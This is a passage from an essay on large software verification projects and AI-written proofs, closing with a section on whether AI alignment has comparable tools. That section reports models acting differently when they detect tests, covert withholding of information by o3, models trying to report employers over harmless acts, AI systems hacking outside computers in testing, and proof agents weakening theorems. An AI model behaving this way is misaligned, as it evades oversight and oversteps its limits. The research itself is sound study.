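Verisoft is a closer comparison because, like seL4, it used Isabelle/HOL and Norbert Schirmer's general framework for program proofs. The German government gave the project €14.8 million over four years. Its researchers wanted a single theorem covering everything from a processor's logic gates, through a compiler, a kernel and a simple operating system, to an email program. By 2008 they had checked about three quarters of the proofs in Isabelle and most of the rest on paper, but had not yet published the final theorem.

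Verisoft's scope was much wider than that of seL4, whose team assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct. However, Verisoft's software ran only on the project's own processor, which hardly anybody used. Its researchers wrote most of the code in C0, a language that looks like C but doesn't allow arithmetic on pointers. Wolfgang Paul, the scientific director, said that a slowdown by a factor of 100 was acceptable if it made verification easier. The seL4 team had set out to stay within 10% of the speed of L4, then the fastest microkernel, on an ordinary ARM processor.

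Two teams using the same proof assistant got very different results, mainly because they had different goals. Their choice of what to verify also affected how much proof they had to write. Verisoft's compiler doesn't optimise and has only 1,500 lines of C0 code, yet its proof took 85,000 lines of Isabelle, twice as many as the whole of CompCert had in 2009. This is probably partly because the researchers verified the compiler twice, first as a function in Isabelle's logic and then as a C0 program. Leroy avoided the second proof by trusting Coq's extraction and the OCaml compiler.

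### How CakeML compiles itself

A verified compiler must itself be compiled. The Verisoft researchers used Isabelle's code generator to produce a first working copy of their compiler, and separately checked the output of an ordinary compilation. They argued that both methods were very unlikely to miss the same error.

The developers of CakeML, working in HOL4, replaced this argument with a theorem. Their compiler is a function in HOL4's logic, and they proved that

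for every program p, the machine code compile(p) behaves as p allows.

This covers every program, so p can be the source code of the compiler itself. HOL4 can calculate compile(p) inside the logic, with its proof kernel checking every step. The result is machine code for the compiler and a theorem that this code is correct. According to Paulson, the developers started with a tiny compiler written in pure logic, proved it correct, and used its language to implement a bigger one.

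CakeML grew out of the ARM6 project through Magnus Myreen's methods, which also helped the seL4 team check GCC's output. It shows how much work a later project can avoid when earlier results are already theorems in the same logic. It can't show that LCF-style tools were necessary, since nobody tried the same thing without one.

### What a solver does

IronFleet and Hyperkernel leave most proof steps to Z3, one of the SMT solvers that the seL4 team used on compiled code. IronFleet's researchers worked in Dafny, a programming language in which each piece of code carries its own specification. Here is the repaired midpoint function in Dafny:

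```
method Midpoint(low: int, high: int) returns (m: int)
  requires 0 <= low <= high
  ensures  low <= m <= high
{
  m := low + (high - low) / 2;
}
```

The `requires` line is an assumption about the inputs, and the `ensures` line is what the code must guarantee. Dafny combines them into a query that checks whether there are integers low and high, with 0 ≤ low ≤ high, for which m is less than low or greater than high. Z3 finds that there are none, which proves the code correct without the user writing any proof steps.

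Dafny would also accept the faulty version, (low + high) / 2, because its type `int` has no upper limit and the sum can't overflow. With a 32-bit type, Dafny would reject the sum. An automatic solver therefore doesn't prevent Bentley's mistake of proving something about the wrong kind of number.

### Hyperkernel

Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, put the correctness of a kernel into the same form. They started from xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. Their kernel has 50 trap handlers, which are the pieces of code that run when a program makes a request or the hardware needs attention. For each handler, they asked Z3 a question of this kind:

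are there an abstract state σ, a detailed state s and inputs x such that R(σ, s) holds, but R(spec(σ, x), code(s, x)) does not?

This turns the simulation condition from the seL4 proof into a search for a counterexample. If Z3 finds one, the programmer gets a kernel state and a request that trigger the bug. If Z3 reports that none exists, the handler matches its specification.

Z3 saved a large amount of human work, because invariants had taken most of the effort in seL4's design proof. Nelson and colleagues still had to state their invariants, in 197 lines of C, but Z3 proved that the handlers preserve them. The invariants and two Python specifications totaled 1,264 lines, for a kernel of 7,419 lines. Z3 checked everything in about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine. Once the supporting libraries existed, one of the researchers could verify a new handler within an hour.

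This required changing what the kernel does. In Unix, the request `dup` gives a program a second number for a file it has already opened, and the standard requires the lowest unused number. The kernel has to search a table for that number, which takes longer if the table is longer. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the number and the kernel only checks that it is free. The check always takes the same small number of steps, so Z3 can consider all of them.

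Every handler must be finite in this way. The researchers moved much of the work of starting a program out of the kernel and into ordinary libraries, where a bug can harm only the program that uses them. But some features don't fit this limit. When an seL4 program revokes a capability, the microkernel must delete every capability derived from it, however long the chain of derivations. Nelson and colleagues say that verifying such operations needs a more expressive logic.

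They also had to take more on trust. The theorem covers an intermediate form of the code inside the LLVM compiler, but not the original C or the final machine code. They tested the start-up code and some assembly code instead of verifying them. UNSAT, the research group behind the kernel, warns that the verification software, including Z3, may also have bugs. No proof kernel checks Z3's answers.

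Hyperkernel's proof, like seL4's, depended heavily on the kernel's design. The researchers built the kernel three times. They abandoned the first version, in Rust, partly because Rust's memory ownership rules suited their kernel badly, and the second, in C, because its memory layout complicated the proofs. They doubt that their method would work on an existing kernel.

### IronFleet

In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues verified two systems that each run on several machines. One keeps copies of a program in step so that the service survives a machine failure, and the other spreads a large lookup table across machines. They proved that both systems give users the same results as a single machine would, even if the network loses, repeats or reorders messages. They also proved that each system eventually makes progress. In the first, a client who keeps sending a request eventually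 gets a reply, provided that the network and enough of the machines work well enough.

Z3 could not find these proofs unaided. The researchers wrote almost 8 lines of proof for each line of code, and proving that a reply would eventually come took 7,869 lines by itself. The main difficulty is statements of the form "for every X there is a Y such that for every Z". Z3 has to choose which values of X and Z to try, and it misses the proof if it tries too few or runs out of time if it tries too many. The researchers therefore hid definitions from Z3 until a proof needed them.

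Hawblitzel and colleagues also modified Dafny to control how often Z3 may expand a recursive definition. Unlike Isabelle, Dafny has no proof kernel to catch a mistake in such a change, so they had to trust Dafny and Z3. They also had to trust Microsoft's .NET compiler and Windows. They made one step of the argument only on paper. That step lets the proofs treat each machine's actions as if they happened one at a time.

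Both systems worked the first time the researchers ran them, and the first system's peak throughput was within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified competitor's.

IronFleet needed fewer lines of proof per line of code than seL4 but more than CompCert, even though CompCert's proof was much less automated. The amount of proof evidently depends at least as much on the system being verified as on the tool's automation.

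### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

By the 2020s a company could choose among all these methods. Amazon rents out virtual machines, many of which may share one physical computer, and manages them with the Nitro Hypervisor. For its Graviton5 processors, Amazon moved the code that isolates customers from one another into a new, small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor must go through this component to access a customer's memory.

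Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced an Isabelle/HOL proof of about 260,000 lines that took three years. InfoQ (2026) reported that the engine became generally available in June 2026, by which time the proof had grown to 330,000 lines. The developers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust that they had defined in Isabelle, and they used separation logic to reason about it.

They proved that the code meets its specification and that one customer's machine can't change another's private data. They also proved confidentiality, which means that if two states look the same to an observer before a step, they still look the same after it. A component that set a public value to 1 whenever a secret bit was 1 would violate this property. Two states that differed only in the secret bit would look different after the step, and the observer could work out the secret.

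The December announcement said that the component behaves as specified for "all operations". Chong, Dockins and colleagues, members of the same team, described a narrower scope in 2026. The proof covers the main requests for managing virtual machines, some power and utility functions, and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. It does not yet cover management of attached devices or the interrupt controller. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware.

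Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that the company chose Isabelle for its balance of expressiveness, automation, readable proofs and ability to handle very large projects. It does not list Isabelle's small proof kernel among the reasons. Familiarity may also have influenced the choice, because Paulson and Konrad Slind both worked on the project.

In addition to its work in Isabelle, the team used Iris, a framework built on Coq, and Verus, a solver-based tool for Rust, for the locks that coordinate several processor cores. One of the team's authors, Bryan Parno, had helped build IronFleet. These researchers evidently saw solvers and proof assistants as complementary.

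### Faster computers, smaller kernels and mixed teams

Computers improved along with the tools between 1980 and 2005. Paulson remembers when a single mainframe with 16 MB of memory served all of Caltech. By the mid-1990s, researchers had their own 100 MHz machines.

The seL4 team's proof check took eight hours in 2012. If it ran at 2 GHz and only clock speed mattered, a machine from the mid-1990s would have needed almost a week, and would probably have had far too little memory. A proof of this size was therefore impractical in 1995, however good the software, though the much smaller CompCert proof might have been possible. Hardware has continued to help since 2012. An ordinary laptop can check a quarter of a million lines of the Nitro proof in half an hour, about ten times as many lines per hour as the seL4 team managed, although some of that gain may come from improvements to Isabelle.

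But slow computers don't explain why the UCLA team stopped, since its members complained that the work was tedious. And VFiasco's researchers could buy the same machines as everyone else.

Small size mattered in every success. seL4, KIT and Hyperkernel all have fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and Amazon verified a small new component instead of its whole hypervisor. Small kernels existed long before 2005, as the UCLA project shows, but by then they had become fast and commercially useful. By 2008, a commercial version of L4 ran on about 100 million mobile phones. Their speed and commercial value made verification much more worthwhile, but did not make the proof much easier than for a kernel of the same size in 1980.

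Tuch and colleagues thought a project could succeed only if it included both people experienced in formal proof and people who understood the kernel's design and performance. They had expected a culture clash between the two groups, but there was none. An undergraduate wrote most of the formal description of L4's interface. Such teams may well be necessary, but they are not enough, because VFiasco had one too. Its main authors included Michael Hohmuth, a co-author of Fiasco.

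### Was an LCF-style tool necessary?

KIT is the clearest evidence that a kernel can be verified without an LCF-style tool. Bevier finished the proof twenty-two years before the seL4 team finished theirs. But KIT was too simple to show whether a kernel like seL4 could be verified without such a tool.

Engineers in industry later used ACL2 to verify the design of the AAMP7, a processor whose built-in microcode keeps programs apart, for certification at EAL7, the highest level of the Common Criteria. They compared the design with the microcode by hand, so this was not a complete proof of the implementation either.

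Hyperkernel is nearly as large as seL4 and took far less work, so it is the strongest counterexample for kernels of a realistic size. It doesn't show that the seL4 team had an alternative in 2004, because it depends on Z3, which did not exist then. It also lacks threads and shared memory pages, and its method can't handle seL4's way of revoking capabilities. IronFleet shows that solvers can support much more complicated arguments, but only with a lot of human guidance, and its programs could rely on .NET and Windows to manage memory and hardware.

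VFiasco used PVS, which is not an LCF-style tool, and failed to verify its kernel. The failure is better explained by C++ and the decision to verify an existing kernel than by the choice of PVS. Other researchers had used PVS to verify Verisoft's processor down to its logic gates, so the tool could handle large, detailed proofs about machines.

No team with the seL4 team's skills and freedom to redesign the kernel tried the proof in PVS or ACL2 in 2005, so there is no decisive comparison. Such a team would have had to trust a larger program and, with ACL2, work around the lack of quantifiers. But PVS has a logic about as expressive as Isabelle's, so a verification in PVS would probably have been feasible.

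## What limits large verifications once AI writes the proofs?

The seL4 proofs took about fifteen years to reach a million lines. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude had written 180 times as many lines of proofs about a collection of open-source software.

AI-written proofs offer a new way to test the claim about mature tools. In 2005, Isabelle and Coq helped their users partly by saving them labour, which AI can now do in another way. Anything still scarce once proofs take little human effort must be something that more labour alone could not have provided.

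### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

Like a tactic in Milner's design, an AI model that writes proofs can propose anything, but only the proof kernel can accept a theorem. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proof scripts is one of the best uses of language models. If a model cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the proof assistant rejects the proof and the model has to try again. A model can therefore be useful even if most of its attempts fail, as can a search procedure built with `ORELSE`.

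In December 2025, the standard proof kernels of Coq, Isabelle and Lean had not been formally verified. Kleppmann was therefore too optimistic when he added that the proof checker is itself verified, making it almost impossible to get an invalid proof past it. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel in July 2026. Still, the developers only had to repair one program, and nobody had to reread millions of lines of proof.

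This protection covers only the proof. Unlike a tactic, which works on a goal somebody else has stated, an AI agent may also write the goal, and no proof kernel can check whether that goal is the right one.

### Language models on seL4's own proofs

seL4 is a hard test for language models because its proofs depend so heavily on the project's own lemmas and tactics. Two early benchmarks, Selene and FVEL, both from 2024, took theorems from the project and asked models to prove them again. Two papers from early 2026 did much better. One was the work by He and colleagues that used Sledgehammer as a baseline, and the other was Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*.

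| Test | Model | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, 2024 | GPT-4 | 340, with short proofs | 27% |
| FVEL, 2024 | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with extra training | 1,077 | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with extra training | 660 | 52% |
| He and colleagues, March 2026 | small models with extra training, plus Isabelle's tools | about 2,800 | up to 78% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the theorems differ. Nearly 40% of Selene's theorems, for example, need only a one-line proof. The two 2026 papers also differ on GPT-4's result, which He and colleagues give as 20%.

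They also tried two general models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on the theorem about swapping two access rights. The human proof mostly uses `wp`, which applies Hoare's rules backwards with the help of the project's lemmas. In simplified form, one of these lemmas is

{every object is valid, and slot S may hold x}  write x to S  {every object is valid}

Suppose slots A and B hold capabilities a and b. Swapping the capabilities means writing b to A and then a to B. Every object must be valid at the end, so by the lemma, every object must be valid before the second write, and B must be allowed to hold a. Applying the lemma to the first write adds the condition that A must be allowed to hold b. The theorem assumes all these conditions, so the proof is complete.

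Both models recognised the setting and tried some relevant tactics, but they misused `wp` and cited lemmas that don't exist. Several rounds of corrections based on Isabelle's error messages didn't help. General mathematical skill helps little here, because the effect of `wp` depends on which lemmas the project has already proved. A model has only about 20,000 seL4 theorems to learn from, and most of the proof scripts list tactics without stating the intermediate goals.

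Both 2026 teams therefore trained their models on the goals as well as the scripts. Zhang et al. had a model write about 200,000 explanations of individual proof steps, and their trained model then produces a whole proof at once. He et al. ask their model for one step at a time. If Isabelle rejects a step, their program tries the same lemmas with other common tactics, or replaces a missing lemma with a similar one. It uses Quickcheck and Nitpick to discard false goals, and Sledgehammer to try to finish the proof if the search gets stuck. In a test with human users, the system reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average.

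Tools built for people also helped a small language model, which suggests that they provided more than convenience. The success rates are already out of date, because by the autumn of 2026 general models were completing far longer proofs about machine code.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company, that produced Claude's 180 million lines. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random bytes to a library and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzz tests on a large amount of open-source software.

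The teams converted existing fuzz tests into specifications automatically, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then had to prove a theorem of this form for each test:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally.

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing can only sample these inputs.

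EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 such tests across the 123 libraries. The proofs are in Rocq and cover compiled RISC-V programs running in a model of Linux. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for an 18,000-instruction program, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 team wrote 23 lines of proof per line of C, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. Claude's proofs are therefore much longer relative to the code they cover, even though they establish a weaker property.

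Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs, in the XML library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

The specifications took little work to write because people had already written the tests and almost everyone wants programs not to crash. But an image decoder that output a blank rectangle for every photograph would satisfy the same theorem. Claude went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its specification. This was possible because a published specification already existed.

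### Signal's guarantees in machine code

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to verify part of Signal, a messaging app whose users need secrecy as well as software that doesn't crash. An AI agent, guided by a person, writes the specification. Other agents then search for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so an agent can't substitute an easier theorem.

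The proofs cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the "Triple Ratchet" that keeps replacing the encryption keys afterwards. The agents proved forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after such a theft. They also proved that the handshake keeps its key secret and that the two parties can authenticate each other.

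Paulson's protocol proofs in the 1990s were about mathematical descriptions of protocols, so a programmer could still implement a sound protocol badly. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect guarantees like Paulson's to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the verified program is a small harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, and doesn't contain all of Signal's library.

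The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to the technical report. The announcement from the same day, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million", perhaps because the lines were counted differently. Nobody needs to read those lines, but the result also depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a definition of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set. That is more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, although the seL4 proof also relied on a definition of C.

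### Models of processors and languages

Both projects verified compiled code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verifying compiled code also lets one model of a processor serve programs in every language.

A dispute from February 2026 shows that verified software can still have bugs in its source code. Symbolic Software had reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by Cryspen, a firm known for verified code, and then published *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). Cryspen responded with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which discusses HACL\*, an older library verified in the language F\*. Users of HACL\* had found bugs in the small pieces of handwritten C around the verified code, such as code that handles byte order on particular processors. Cryspen concedes that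 a proof about the F\* code is not an unconditional proof about the program people run.

A proof about machine code covers those handwritten pieces too, but it requires an accurate model of the machine, preferably a machine that people use. Anthropic acknowledged that most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Its proofs are for RISC-V and musl, a simpler C library.

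Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, contrasts two implementations of `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, while the version glibc uses on the x86 processor that Leip's team chose has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Even a trivial program runs the glibc version, because glibc calls `strcmp` while starting up.

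Using AI models guided by human experts, the team began in mid-September 2026 and had a Lean model and a first complete proof about an x86 program by the end of October. Their theorem assumes a specific processor model and no outside interference with the program, among other conditions. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins. These restrictions are reasonable for a first result, but a reader would not guess them from the words "formally verified" alone.

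Programming languages can be harder to model than processors. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice its meaning is whatever the standard implementation, CPython, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate that implementation into Lean function by function. For example, the Lean version of the function that counts the numbers in a range uses arithmetic that wraps round at 2⁶⁴, as the C code does. Bentley's proof went wrong because it left out this kind of detail.

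The agents test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent has to approve the result. By November 2026 they had covered 16% of CPython in 613,318 lines and found 418 bugs to report. About 55 of these could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

AI can therefore also do much of the work of writing models. Checking that a model is right is harder. Leroy's ways of checking CompCert's definition of C were expert review, testing, and comparison with independently written definitions. AI makes the last two much easier, but tests of a model, like tests of a program, cover only the inputs somebody tries.

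### True theorems that say too little

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. The researchers gave an AI system a deliberately wrong piece of algebra, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system translated it into Lean like this:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

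The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Because the assumption is never true, anything follows from it, and Lean will accept a proof. If x were a real number, about 1.465 would satisfy the assumption, and the theorem would be false. Cornish and colleagues saw such silent changes in every specially trained translator they tested, most often in those best at translating correct statements.

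Tolmach and Klaus collect other evidence that AI often writes well-formed specifications that don't match what they are meant to describe. When one AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean, 89.5% were well-formed but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In a test on models of real distributed systems, AI-written specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. When asked to describe a program called Etcd, Claude more or less reproduced a specification from the appendix of a well-known paper. The result passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd.

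Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise it takes. But customers of such companies report something similar about their own work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, which describes using Claude to check a cryptographic argument, reports that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, with dozens of rounds of review. A full protocol can require somebody to read a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this much easier than checking every step of the original paper by hand.

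For seL4, the abstract specification took months of work and the proofs took years. Those proportions are now reversed because the proofs take much less work, not because specifications have become harder to write.

Handing the proofs to AI may also leave bugs in the specification unreported. People found many bugs in seL4's two specifications because they were struggling with the proof. An AI agent can notice such bugs too, as the reports from CPython and OSS-Fuzz show. But if its only task is to complete a proof, it may do better at that task by weakening the theorem than by reporting the bug. This is a good reason for DeepMind's rule that the agents must prove the approved specification.

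According to Keles, people used to assume that a "formally verified" program had a meaningful theorem behind it, because a team had spent years on the proof and other experts had examined it. AI can now produce such proofs faster than experts can review what has been proved. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the proved properties instead. Keles doubts that a complete statement of correctness exists for some software, such as user interfaces, much as Morrisett did for web browsers in 2009.

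### Checking time and upkeep

Computers can check proofs of this size fast enough, at least for now. An ordinary laptop would take 13 hours to check the 6.5 million lines about Signal and 15 days to check Claude's 180 million lines, if it checked them as fast as it checks Amazon's Isabelle proof. Lean and Rocq may be faster or slower, but the 123 libraries don't depend on one another's proofs, so many machines can share the work.

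Upkeep is harder to predict, because the large AI-written proofs are only weeks old. A proof about compiled code applies to one particular file, which changes with a new version of the library and can change with a new version of the compiler, even if the source code stays the same. The seL4 team has spent as much as two person-years repairing proofs after a single set of changes. If an AI system can write a new proof each time, upkeep becomes a computing expense. If it can't, a person would have to repair hundreds of thousands of lines that no human has written or read. Zhang and colleagues generate step-by-step explanations partly for that situation, though their model works on much smaller proofs.

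### Does AI make libraries less important?

The best evidence that AI can write large proofs comes from Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began formalising the proof in Lean in 2024 and expected the project to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished a complete proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. In a smaller example from software, kirancodes describes how ten agents implemented zlib in Lean and proved the implementation correct. A team starting on a kernel like seL4 today could probably leave much of the work on frameworks, tools and libraries to AI.

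But Claude built on about twenty years of work by mathematicians on how to formalise a proof of this kind, and much of what they learned was available in Lean. The failures on seL4's `wp` tactic suggest that models do worse when they have less to draw on. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, points out that every AI system that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs used Lean. He has a stake in Lean's success, but the pattern fits the idea that AI does best where people have already built the most. He also argues that automation still matters for software. Verifying something as large as Signal produces thousands of small conditions, and he expects the work to be "slow and painful" without fast procedures for dealing with them.

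Both arguments seem right, but about different parts of a library. Stored theorems save less work than they used to, since AI can prove a missing lemma again in minutes. Shared definitions remain valuable because a person has to trust them. If a hundred projects share one definition of the x86 instruction set, experts need to examine it only once, and work on one of the projects is likely to reveal a mistake. If an AI system writes a new definition for each project, somebody has to examine a hundred. Leip makes this argument for both the proof checker and the processor model, since the effort they require is spread over every program that people verify with them.

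In 1985, Cambridge LCF had no negative numbers. An author as productive as Claude could have added them quickly, along with most of the packages that HOL and Isabelle gained over the next twenty years, but the computers of the time could not have checked millions of lines of proof. People would also have had reason to believe the results only if the author used Milner's abstract type, which had been available since the 1970s.

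## Does AI alignment lack tools of this kind?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend without causing harm, including when nobody is checking. Alignment researchers have many tools for testing and studying AI models, but none can establish a general claim about a model's behaviour the way a proof kernel establishes a theorem. Some researchers think such tools are possible but nobody has finished building them. Others think no tool can help until somebody states precisely what it should check, and some expect proofs to be useful mainly for the software around a model.

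### Tests instead of a checker

A proof kernel can check a proof from any author, and a theorem it accepts holds in every case the theorem covers. The nearest equivalent in alignment is an evaluation, a set of test tasks with a way of grading the model's answers. Many researchers write evaluations in Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024. According to the newsletter *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods* (2026), Inspect was becoming a standard around the start of 2025.

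An evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that gets the model to attempt them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. Suppose the dataset contains 200 requests for help with a crime, and the model refuses them all. A model that complied with 1.5% of such requests would refuse all 200 only about 5% of the time, so the tested model's failure rate is probably below 1.5%. But the rate could still be 1%, and a service that receives a million such requests a day would then help with 10,000 crimes a day. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the ones in the dataset, but people who want help with a crime will try wordings that nobody has tested.

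Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the search for bad behaviour. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and another model grades the conversation. In a first trial of 14 models in 111 situations, some models tried to report their employer for supposed wrongdoing that the instructions had made plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

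Petri resembles Quickcheck more than a proof kernel. A single conversation can show that a model sometimes deceives its user, just as one pair of lists can refute a lemma. If Petri finds nothing, the model may still deceive people in situations that the auditor didn't try.

Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

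This matters because there is evidence that models behave better when they think somebody is testing them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about a rule against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement would disappear in real use.

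Proof assistants don't have this problem. Someone writing a proof script may know that a proof kernel will check it, but can't exploit this without finding a bug in the kernel, as with the Collatz "disproof". An accepted theorem also can't become false after the check. By contrast, a model's good behaviour in a test is only a sample of what it does, and the model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

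### Stating the goal

The abstract specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines, and CompCert's main theorem fits on one. A comparable theorem about a language model f might be:

for every input x, f(x) is not harmful.

Most of this is already precise, because a language model is a mathematical function and its developers know the value of every parameter. But the word "harmful" is hard to define. Whether an answer about chemistry is harmful depends on who is asking and what they do next, and the input x may not contain either fact.

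AI companies describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. People and AI models can use these documents to grade answers, but a proof needs definitions that leave nothing to judgement.

Narrower rules are easier to formalise. "The agent must not send a file from the customer folder to an outside address" could be a specification if the folder and the addresses were defined. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations of such rules into formal language often have the wrong meaning.

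According to the review, the most mature approach is runtime monitoring, in which a separate program checks each action just before the agent takes it. It is also the only approach in the review that has demonstrably been used in production. Its guarantees cover only a single step or a short sequence of steps, and a series of safe steps can still lead to an unsafe result. The review cites an experiment in which blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. For example, an agent changing a flight might cancel the old ticket and then be blocked from buying a new one, which would leave the customer without a flight even though the monitor enforced its rule correctly.

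### Libraries, automation and a common measure

Alignment does have shared libraries, especially for interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its answers. TransformerLens, for example, lets a researcher run an open model and record or change the numbers inside it. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies one set of internal numbers from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", those numbers carried information about the city.

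This experiment shows cause and effect, but only for one model and two sentences. Other parts of the model might carry the same information in other sentences. A new model also has different weights, so a finding about the old one becomes a hypothesis to test again. Researchers can reuse the methods on the next model, but they have to retest most of the conclusions. By contrast, a theorem about lists in Isabelle's library remains true however many programs people verify with it.

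Some new libraries contain definitions and theorems that could accumulate in this way. *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods* describes CSLib, a Lean library of computer science modelled on the mathematics library mathlib, but expresses doubt that real software draws much on the undergraduate curriculum. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a Lean framework for defining, training and verifying neural networks. Its uses include proving that a network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input can't change the network's answer.

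A small example shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a network takes inputs a and b, calculates y = max(0, 2a − b), and answers "cat" if y is greater than 1. The inputs are a = 1 and b = 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. Then 2a is between 1.8 and 2.2, and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, so y is between 1.2 and 1.8, and the network answers "cat" for every permitted change. This is a theorem about the network's answer, and it doesn't show that the inputs came from a picture of a cat.

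Alignment is best supplied with automation, since AI models can write test situations, play the user and grade the results. But automation in a proof assistant doesn't have to be sound. Sledgehammer, for example, could use an unsound translation because Metis found the proof again through Isabelle's proof kernel. There is no comparable check on the model that grades a Petri conversation, so people have to read a sample of its judgements and decide whether they agree.

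The two fields also measure success differently. A verification team can publish its theorem and assumptions, and anyone can rerun the proof, whereas an alignment team usually publishes scores that depend on the choice of tasks, the grader and how much the model could guess about the test. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardised testing tools that include formal checks. He points out that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked other organisations' computers during testing, while an OpenAI system produced new mathematics with proofs that outsiders could check. Taylor runs the company Axiomatic AI, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the contrast is fair.

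Some researchers want to replace scores with certificates. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-language conference PLDI, presented methods for certifying properties such as a low risk of catastrophic conversations. According to its abstract, the resulting guarantees generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Someone still has to define which conversations count as catastrophic and which ones the certificate covers.

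### Proofs about what a small transformer does

The most direct attempt to turn interpretability into proof is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest number in a short list. In the main experiment, the lists had four numbers, each with 64 possible values. The specification was trivial, so the only difficulty was proving how often each network met it.

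One proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million, which is easy for a computer. This gives the network's exact accuracy, which was over 99% on average. But lists of ten numbers would require about 10¹⁸ runs, and a real language model has far too many possible inputs to try.

Finding a shorter proof requires some understanding of how the network works. Each of these networks has one layer of attention, a mechanism that takes a weighted average of information from the numbers in the list. Each number gets a score, and a number with score s gets e^(s−t) times as much weight as one with score t. The networks had learned to give larger numbers higher scores and to copy the number with the most weight.

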